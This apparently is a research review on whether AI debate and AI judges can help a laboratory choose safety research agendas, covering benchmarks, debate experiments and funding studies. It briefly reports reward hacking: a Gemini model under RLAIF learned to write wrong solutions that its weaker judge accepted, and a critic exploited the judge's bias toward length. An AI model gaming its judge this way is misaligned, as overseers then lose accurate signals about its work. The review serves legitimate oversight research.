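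Much of Fable 5's difficulty came from pairs of proposals written for the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. Researchers followed an instruction to judge the proposals themselves, not how well they answered the question. The models were given the same instruction but still tended to favour the more direct answer. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. An AI judge in a debate might also favour whichever agenda best fits the wording of the question, and a laboratory could check for this by rewording the question.

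The models also seem to value different things from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' preferences correlated only weakly with those ratings (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel (0.36 to 0.51), while the models' novelty ratings had little connection with their own preferences. An AI judge could therefore understand a debate well and still choose differently from the head of research.

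### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Experts who can't agree on an answer may still agree on which arguments are good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test called LMCA on this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Experts rate, from 0 to 1, how central the criticised point is to the position, how successfully the critique attacks it, and how correct and clear the critique is. They also give an overall rating. The topics include philosophy, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

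One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it between 0 and 0.05 overall, because a statement about what somebody believes is only a fact about that person. Another critique is that the second premise isn't purely factual, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. It received ratings between 0.95 and 1. To rate these critiques, the experts didn't have to settle whether moral conclusions can ever follow from facts. Claude Opus 4, an older model, gave the first critique 0.9.

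Cooper and colleagues tested how far raters could agree on 52 critiques. Four to six people rated each critique independently, and the group then spent seven to eight hours discussing the ratings. Raters were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the separate scores, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank, including one about a critique whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected. The three that stayed large were about how to interpret a text, how convincing an imagined example was, and whether the criticized position already accounted for the objection.

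This supports the claim that people can judge arguments more consistently than conclusions. But all the raters took part in the same discussions, so their final agreement may partly reflect standards they worked out together. Having a separate pair discuss the same material, as in TASTE, would show whether another group reached the same ratings.

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader score, 60% of which comes from this dataset. Another 20% comes from a test of consistency, which checks, for example, whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A". The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the index, with 73.6 compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores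 had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to lose its ability to distinguish between the best models in about a year.

A high LMCA score still means that a model agrees with people. Epoch AI reports the score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The highest achievable score on LMCA alone is about 85, because expert ratings contain noise.

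Researchers can also use the ratings to train a judge. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen 3.6-27B to give a critique a single rating without writing out any reasoning. Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the AI-written critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, while the trained model gave none of them such a high score. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised a style.

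Such a judge could filter fluent nonsense out of a debate. Using it to reward debaters would be riskier, because they would learn to exploit its mistakes. Its developers expect this to be a major problem. The judge also gives the head of research a number with no explanation, so it can't show why a critique fails.

### From good arguments to a good decision

A judge can assess every argument correctly and still make a poor choice. Suppose two judges agree that an experiment favours agenda A by 3 to 1. One started with odds of 4 to 1 against A, and the other with odds of 4 to 1 in favour. The first then gives A a 43% chance of being better, and the second gives it 92%. The experiment can't show which starting point was right. This may explain how Cooper and colleagues' raters could agree about a critique's strength while holding opposite views on its conclusion.

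Using several judges creates a further problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose an agenda is worth pursuing only if its method will work and its problem is important. The first judge accepts both claims, the second accepts only that the method will work, and the third accepts only that the problem is important. Each claim has a majority of two to one, so a vote on the claims would approve the agenda. But two of the three judges think the agenda isn't worth pursuing, so a vote on the agenda itself would reject it. Better ratings of the arguments wouldn't settle which vote should count, so the laboratory has to decide.

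Ratings also cover only the arguments that somebody made. An experienced researcher's doubt that nobody can put into words gets no rating, and the judge may assume from its absence that there is nothing to worry about. A laboratory could partly guard against this by asking its researchers for their private preferences before the debate. If the debate then reversed the view of someone with a good record on similar choices, the head of research would have a reason to look for what the debaters had missed.

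Cooper and colleagues assume that rating arguments helps people reach better conclusions, and their evidence is mainly that people do reason this way. The two benchmarks are only weak evidence on whether models that judge arguments well also judge research proposals well. Opus 5 led the index of conceptual reasoning but scored 51% on TASTE when predicting a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for its own judgement instead, it scored 62%, but so did Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. With only 92 pairs, TASTE can't show whether Opus 5 is any better than other models at judging proposals.

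## Debate experiments: when an opposing argument helps the judge

Researchers test debate by giving judges questions with known answers, withholding the answers, and measuring how often the judges choose correctly after seeing the arguments. By late 2026, they had done this with short stories, code, logic puzzles, mathematics, exam questions and little-known facts about technology. An opposing argument often helped judges, but under conditions that many research proposals would not meet. No published experiment appears to have tested debate on proposals with known outcomes.

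### Hidden and visible evidence

Debate's clearest early gains came on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when people did the debating. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found the same with language models, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Under consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, because they agreed with the consultant more often, whether the consultant was right or wrong.

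Part of the benefit came from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where no information was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

A head of research can read a proposal and the papers it cites, so choosing a research direction is closer to the second setting. But nobody has time to read a whole literature, and a debater who finds the one relevant result among thousands of papers helps the judge in much the same way as one who quotes from a story the judge can't see.

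### A critic that knows more and a judge that checks

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what makes debate work when the judge can see everything. A model called the proposer solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, running on the same model, was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because no model has to defend an answer it would rate as incorrect.

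The judges' score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
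| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The first pairing has two gains because the researchers tried two versions of the judge's instructions. They consider the smaller gain more reliable. In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by making judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong solutions. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

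Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In all five pairings, checking was easier for a model than solving, so that alone isn't enough. Second, the judge must check the critic's objection. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges often just summarised it. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which could partly explain the result.

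*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where the critic changed the verdict. The task was to build a tree of n connected nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n. The smallest possible sum is actually 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are attached directly to the root. The root's subtree has n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic gave the example n = 3 and s = 3, where the minimum sum is 5. The judge worked through it and rejected the program.

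In another case, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection after drawing up a table that showed the program handling that input separately, which the code did not do.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. For tasks like these, a laboratory could save money by asking for a single independent critique.

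### Do research proposals meet the two conditions?

An AI critic may know better than the head of research which of two methods will score higher, since the system that Wen and colleagues trained did better at this than a majority of experts. Nobody has shown such an advantage in judging which safety proposal is better. Even the best model in TASTE predicted researchers' preferences less accurately than other researchers did. Those preferences may be wrong, but this result gives a laboratory no reason to assume that the critic is the better judge.

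Elasky and colleagues recommend checking this before relying on debate for a new kind of question. A developer would test the critic and the judge separately on a few examples with known answers. Almost no such examples exist for research agendas.

The second condition fails when the judge can't check the critic's objection. A judge can look up the paper if the critic says another team has already tried the idea. But if the critic says the agenda will stall in two years, the judge has no simple case like n = 3 to work through. Even a conscientious judge would then have to decide whether to take the critic's word for it, as the judges in the unsuccessful pairings did.

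A laboratory could require debaters to include in each objection something the judge can check, such as a passage, a calculation or a quick experiment. But as Bowkis and colleagues warned, the judge would still have to decide how much to infer from the result about the larger question.

Rebuttals may also matter more for research proposals than they did for code. A judge who can run through a counterexample doesn't need the proposer's reply, but when the judge can't test an objection, the reply may show that the objection rests on a misreading. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will eventually help with research proposals and experimental plans, but they have not tested it on either.

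### Two advisers who may change their minds

A judge can also get a second view without an opponent. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used difficult exam questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. Small, much weaker models acted as judges.

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
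| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Debate helped the judges find the two plausible answers, but choosing between those two at random would have been right about half the time. Judges did better when they saw two independent arguments, even though neither model replied to the other. Elasky and colleagues found otherwise on code, where adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate. Judge strength is one likely reason for the difference, because Jiang and colleagues' stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with cooperation.

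In the cooperative version, the two models looked for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depended, and either model could adopt the other's answer. They agreed in at least 96% of cases. The judge then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the method's accuracy depended almost entirely on the two models. Always taking the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than any of the methods.

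Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models were honestly trying to find the answer. If that assumption is false, or if both models make the same mistake, a judge who accepts whatever they agree on offers little protection against wrong answers. A laboratory could still use the cooperative discussion to find the crux of a dispute between two research agendas, and then decide whether an experiment could settle it.

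### Judges who already have an opinion

A head of research usually has a view before making a decision. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. The study asked 507 people about technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person in the debate condition read one exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

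Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise under debate was statistically significant, but the judges in that group started lower and had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

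Judges were more often right when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those that judges gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident. If confidence predicts accuracy as well for research questions as it did for these factual ones, a laboratory could act on the confident verdicts and gather more evidence for the rest.

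Combining several judges' votes also helped. The accuracy of group majorities rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Having people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

Discussion harmed some panels of AI judges. In seven-judge panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority who were right switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models, the first rate fell to 11.1% and the second rose to 27.8%. A laboratory that uses a panel should therefore mix its models or collect votes without discussion.

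Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew the AI system's answer before they began to evaluate it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was right most of the time. Its initial answers were correct on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read arguments for both answers.

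People were right 71% of the time after talking to the model, while the model itself was right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy, but it did make them defer to the model less. Those who read both arguments multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 3 on average, compared with about 5 for the others. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

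The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. One group also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate.

Neither group did better than the model. Participants who had the list were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the part of the study that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten people who worked without AI help were right 73% of the time, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

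Extra time for research may therefore make a head of research more confident in a bad recommendation. A laboratory could reduce this risk by having the judge record a preference before seeing any AI output, and by presenting both cases together without revealing which one the model favours. Recchia and colleagues warn that the second precaution may fail if the judge can guess which one that is.

### Using debate as a training reward

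All of these experiments used debate to help a judge with an answer, without training the debaters on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained the debaters with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions.

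Without a critic, the Gemini model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside it raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy held up much better as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. For research proposals, stable accuracy would matter more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

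The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the critiques lost some nuance. Anyone training on research proposals could notice a critic that always wins, but a critic that had learned which objections the judge overrates could be much harder to detect, since Kenton and colleagues used known answers to track the judge's accuracy.

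### Tournaments of research ideas

Some systems already rank research ideas by argument. The best known, Google's AI co-scientist, is a group of AI agents that propose scientific hypotheses, debate them and develop the strongest. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) offered it to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. Gottweis and colleagues described it in Nature the same day. According to Nature Asia, they intend it to work alongside scientists.

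The system ranks hypotheses through a tournament. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, on the scale that chess players use. The system pairs two hypotheses, simulates a scientific debate about them and picks a winner. Leading hypotheses get debates of several turns, while weaker ones get a quicker comparison.

In the standard Elo formula, hypothesis A's expected score against B is

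E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one match counts. If K is 32 and two hypotheses both have 1,200 points, the winner moves to 1,216 and the loser to 1,184. If a hypothesis with 1,200 points beats one with 1,400, its expected score was only 0.24, so it gains 24 points.

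An Elo rating therefore measures how often an idea wins in front of this judge. Debate researchers measure winning separately from correctness. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, reports both a debater's win rate and the judge's accuracy. A tournament of untested hypotheses has no known correct answers to check the judge against, so it can measure only win rates. Running more matches reduces noise in the ratings, but it doesn't correct the bias of a judge that overvalues novelty.

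A model's own opinion may also influence the result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If one model argues for both hypotheses, it is likely to argue better for the one it already prefers. That helps the judge when the model's initial view is right, but a laboratory could have learned that view by asking the model directly, without running a debate.

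Careful procedure can make such rankings more consistent. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn that free-form judgements of research ideas change with writing style and the order in which the ideas appear. They compared proposals from four models in 1,200 pairs, hiding which model wrote each proposal and showing every pair in both orders. The ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the data, and the differences came from the quality of the proposed tests and measurements, not from fluent writing. These results are good evidence that the ranking is reliable, but they don't show whether the top model's proposals would succeed when carried out.

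Scientists have tested some of the co-scientist's suggestions. For example, some of the existing drugs it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited the cancer cells in the laboratory. These results show that the system can produce good ideas, but they are weak evidence that its tournament identifies the best ones. The scientists concentrated on highly rated suggestions and used their own judgement to choose among them. If suggestions from the middle of the ranking would have worked equally often, the debates did not improve the selection.

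A laboratory could check whether top-rated ideas succeed more often than middling ones by testing a random sample of each, without telling the experimenters which were which. If 50% of the top ideas and 20% of the others would succeed, testing about 30 from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. This is practical for drugs in cell cultures, but not for year-long research agendas.

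### The missing test

*rTaste* (2026) comes closest to testing debate on research choices. AI agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted the results. The study compared these predictions with the outcomes of every proposal, including those an agent would not have chosen. The agents worked once alone and once as a team, and the team's proposals were not measurably better on average. But the study did not test whether a debate would help a judge choose among the proposals.

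Researchers could build that test from such proposals, or from the pairs of methods that Mule and colleagues collected, using only pairs whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. Judges would choose the better option in each pair under one of four conditions:

- They see only the two proposals.
- They also see a model's recommendation and its argument.
- They see two independent arguments, one for each proposal.
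- They see the model's recommendation and an independent critique of it.

The researchers would also record how often the model's recommendation was right, because a judge who is right less often than the model makes the decisions less accurate. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% would take about 1,160 judgements per condition. AI judges could provide these quickly, but human judges who spent 20 minutes on each pair would need nearly 390 hours per condition.

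The average could hide the most important result, which is accuracy on pairs where the model recommended the worse option. The researchers should report this separately, since a laboratory needs the critic in those cases. They should also measure whether the critic alone predicts better than the judge alone, and whether the judges checked the critic's claims. If debate failed, these measurements would help show whether the critic had nothing useful to add or the judges had not used what it said.

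Even a clear success would apply only to choosing between methods or small experiments. To test something closer to a choice of research direction, a laboratory could have AI agents pursue both options in each pair for several weeks before comparing the results. It would pay for twice as much research, but it would learn what both choices produced.

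## Funding studies: does judging by argument favour legible, short-term research?

A debater can win only with a legible case, meaning one they can explain and defend to the judge during the debate. The hypothesis is that judges will therefore approve projects with measurable, near-term results more often than the projects' value warrants.

Even an unbiased judge will favour legible projects to some extent. Suppose the average proposal is worth 5 out of 10, and the evidence on projects A and B suggests that each is worth 8. The evidence for A is solid, so the judge moves 80% of the way from 5 to 8 and estimates 7.4. The evidence for B is thin, so the judge moves only 30% of the way and estimates 5.9. Choosing A is reasonable, even if B later proves just as good. Debate could narrow the gap by supplying better evidence about B. The judge is biased only if they score B below the 5.9 that the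 evidence supports.

### Three biases

People who call funders conservative may mean a bias against novelty, against long horizons, or against whatever the judge finds hard to grasp. A project can suffer from one of these biases without the others. Following patients for 30 years with a standard questionnaire is slow but neither new nor hard to understand. A new kind of deception test may give results within a week. An old problem in decision theory may baffle a head of research who would easily understand both the patient study and the deception test.

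### Novelty and unfamiliar subjects

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied novelty and unfamiliarity in the same experiment. A US medical school had invited short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150. Each of 142 medical researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease, scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

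The evaluators furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about one point higher than the closest ones did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if judges marked down whatever was unfamiliar. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more of a proposal's faults. The outsiders were accomplished medical researchers, though, so the result may not apply to a judge who can't follow a proposal at all.

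This matters for debate because an opposing debater can tell an outsider about the faults an expert would find. The outsider's scores would probably fall, but they could still choose better between two projects if both faced equally good criticism.

Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting the pairs of a proposal's subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points below the least novel. Nearly all of the drop was among the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little more novelty raised the scores of less novel proposals. Experts and outsiders penalised novelty about equally.

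The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise because researchers can randomly assign evaluators but not the novelty of a proposal. The novelty analysis also used only the 689 scores for which the researchers had enough information about the applicants. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really were worse on average.

A much larger study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), analysed which of 103,164 NIH grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 led to renewal. More novel research was more likely to be renewed, but riskier research was less likely to be, on all four measures of risk. The riskiest tenth of grants had a lower renewal rate than the safest tenth. The gap was 9.5 percentage points when risk was measured by how extreme the results were, 11.1 points by how much the work disrupted its field,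 6.9 points by how far investigators had moved from their earlier work, and 4.0 points by how much their topics stood out from their colleagues'.

The two studies' findings on novelty may differ because they cover different stages. Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators saw only ideas, while NIH's reviewers considered people who had already won a grant and published results from it. A judge of research agendas is usually closer to the position of Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators.

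Azoulay and Greenblatt also inferred risk from what each grant had produced, so reviewers may have been responding sensibly to failures. Among the grants that NIH renewed, patents cited the publications of risky grants more often than those of safer ones, which suggests that reviewers held risky work to too high a standard. But risky projects vary more in their results, so the ones that pass review could do better on average even under a fair standard.

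### What criticism does to a judge

Unlike those studies, *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how reviewers respond to criticism from others. It used two real grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and could then change their own. Those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.73 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46. Evaluators who saw lower scores also tended to explain themselves by listing further weaknesses in the proposal.

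The difference is less certain than it looks. Only evaluators who had given a middling score could be shown either higher or lower scores. In the simplest analysis, this group changed their scores by 0.63 and 0.56 points, though the gap widened when Lane and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The evaluators also saw only scores, without arguments.

Gallo and Schmaling, in *Peer review* (2022), came closer to testing judgement by argument. They gave reviewers mock comments on a proposal and varied the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did.

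In a debate between two agendas, both are attacked, so a judge who overreacts to criticism won't automatically favour either. But the judge may choose the agenda with fewer weaknesses over the one with more promise. Suppose agenda A has a 90% chance of producing 1 unit of value and agenda B has a 20% chance of producing 10. B is worth more than twice as much on average (2 units compared with 0.9), but A's debater can truthfully say that B will probably fail. B's debater then has to persuade the judge that the larger payoff makes up for the likely failure.

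### Long horizons

The value of novel research often takes longer to become clear. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied the citations of about 1.06 million articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of distant fields. Only 11% of the articles made a new combination.

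Wang and colleagues found that, over 14 years, the most novel articles had 40% higher odds than comparable conventional ones of being among the most cited 1% in their field. In the first three years, however, they were less likely to reach that level. Moderately novel articles showed an advantage only in citation counts covering nine years or more. Training an AI judge on three-year citation counts would therefore teach it to prefer conventional work, even if every count were correct.

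These results are about the measure, not human judges, who might recognise a novel paper's promise before the citations arrive. The advantage is also small in absolute terms. If a conventional article has a 1% chance of becoming a big hit, 40% higher odds mean a chance of about 1.4%.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) is the best-known evidence that patient funding changes research. It compared 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with other scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for funding. HHMI typically funded people for five years, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. An NIH grant typically lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project, and NIH was less forgiving of failure at renewal.

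After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI funding raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks, since better scientists doing the same kind of work should have had fewer flops.

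The comparison can't isolate the effect of a long horizon, because HHMI also offered more money, better feedback, more freedom and more prestige, and it chose its scientists for their promise. But HHMI investigators who applied for NIH grants between 2003 and 2008 received worse scores than the comparison group, despite their stronger records. Their proposals may have been riskier, or the investigators may have put less effort into applying for money they needed less.

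Azoulay and colleagues open with the case of Mario Capecchi, who asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the introduced DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and it worked within four years. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. People remember the story because he succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such reviewers are wrong. But the reviewers' objection was specific, expert and easy to defend in argument, and only the experiment could refute it.

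### Rewarding the part that people can measure

Even a judge who chose perfectly among the available proposals could distort research by changing which proposals people write. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of effect in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If putting effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into the others, paying more for the measurable tasks leads the worker to neglect the rest.

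A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. A researcher puts effort m into work with measurable results and effort u into everything else. Each unit of m earns a reward r, and each unit of u brings a satisfaction s, such as the pleasure of understanding something. The researcher chooses m and u to maximise

rm + su − (½m² + ½u² + ½mu)

where the part in brackets is the cost of effort. Its last term makes each kind of work more tiring when the researcher is already doing a lot of the other. The best choice is m = (4r − 2s)/3 and u = (4s − 2r)/3, as long as neither is negative.

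If r and s are both 1, the researcher puts 0.67 units of effort into measured work (m) and 0.67 into unmeasured work (u). If r rises to 1.5, m doubles to 1.33 and u halves to 0.33. If r reaches 2, the researcher stops doing unmeasured work. If unmeasured work is worth three times as much per unit to the laboratory as measured work, raising r from 1 to 1.5 lowers the total value of the research from 2.67 to 2.33, even though every measurable result improves.

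A laboratory that rewarded AI researchers for proposals that won debates could have the same problem if measurable results won more debates. The researchers would write fewer proposals of other kinds, and the judge would not know which proposals had gone unwritten. Holmström and Milgrom proposed weakening the reward, sometimes to a fixed wage, and putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A laboratory could similarly set aside a budget for hard-to-measure research and fund those projects without requiring them to win debates.

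### Legible and illegible safety problems

A preference for legible research could do particular harm in AI safety, according to an argument by Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved. Dai's examples include a model that would help terrorists build biological weapons.
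2. Leaders may well deploy a system despite an illegible problem, because they don't see or understand it.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to deployment and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.
4. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this cost, so it is worth more if other things are equal.
5. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

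Suppose a company needs three years to solve its legible problems and five to solve the illegible ones, and it deploys as soon as the legible ones are solved. It deploys two years too early. If extra researchers solve the legible problems in two years, it deploys three years too early. If someone instead convinces its leaders that the illegible problems matter, it waits five years.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies deploy systems despite problems that everybody can see, solving those problems makes the systems safer without bringing deployment forward much. Dai replied that the argument could instead refer to problems likely to delay deployment. That fixes the logic, but the argument then applies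 to fewer problems and gives less reason to avoid legible safety work in general.

Another commenter objected that legibility is "a two-place word", meaning that a problem is legible to somebody in particular. Many safety researchers already understand dangers that politicians and the public don't. Whether a project counts as legible work therefore depends on whose decision it is meant to affect, so researchers who accept Dai's reasoning may still disagree about which problems it favours.

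Dai also considers a counterargument that he attributes to Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate proposal. Researchers may have to solve legible problems, such as aligning current models, before they can make progress on less legible ones. Some problems may also stay obscure because they don't matter much. The commenter who raised the xAI contract asked for examples of problems that once seemed obscure and later proved important. Such examples would be useful evidence against this second possibility.

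If Dai is right, a laboratory that lets debates choose its safety research risks more than inefficiency, because the debates would favour problems the head of research already understands, and solving those would bring the next release closer.

### How a debater could make a problem legible

Dai's fifth premise also suggests an argument for debate. A debater who represents an obscure problem can win only by making the judge understand it, so debate rewards the work that Dai considers most valuable. In the debate over the team-year, for example, the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 made a speculative worry about deception tests concrete.

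A strong debater can also point out when a higher benchmark score wouldn't make a model safer. Measurable plans may be easier to attack than vague ones, because they commit to a sample size, a method and a deadline.

However, the opponent of an obscure project has an incentive to keep it obscure, for example by demanding early results that no such project could provide. A debater may also redescribe the project as something easier to defend. A plan to understand how a model forms its goals might become a plan to raise a score for detecting them, and the judge would then approve a different project. Some good reasons for a project may still be impossible to put into words. Debaters who can explain a real problem clearly can also use that skill to make an unimportant one look urgent.

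### Evidence that would decide between the two effects

A laboratory could test for the three biases without waiting for any research to succeed. It would write two versions of a proposal that differ in one respect and randomly assign each judge to read one. To test for a bias against difficulty, one version would use plain language and the other technical language. To test for a bias against long horizons, the first results would be due in six months in one version and three years in the other, with the same final benefit and chance of success. The laboratory would have to state in advance how much a delay should count, because preferring earlier results isn't always a mistake. To test for a bias against novelty, the versions would differ only in the stated number of people who had tried the approach, with the chance of success again held fixed.

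Each version would compete against the same rival project, with some judges reading only the proposals and others also hearing a debate. If debate makes obscure work legible, it should shrink the difference in win rate between the plain and technical versions. If debate favours whatever is easiest to defend, that difference should grow, or the three-year version should lose more often than the agreed discount justifies. If a project wins half the time without debate, detecting a fall to 40% would take about 305 judgements in each group.

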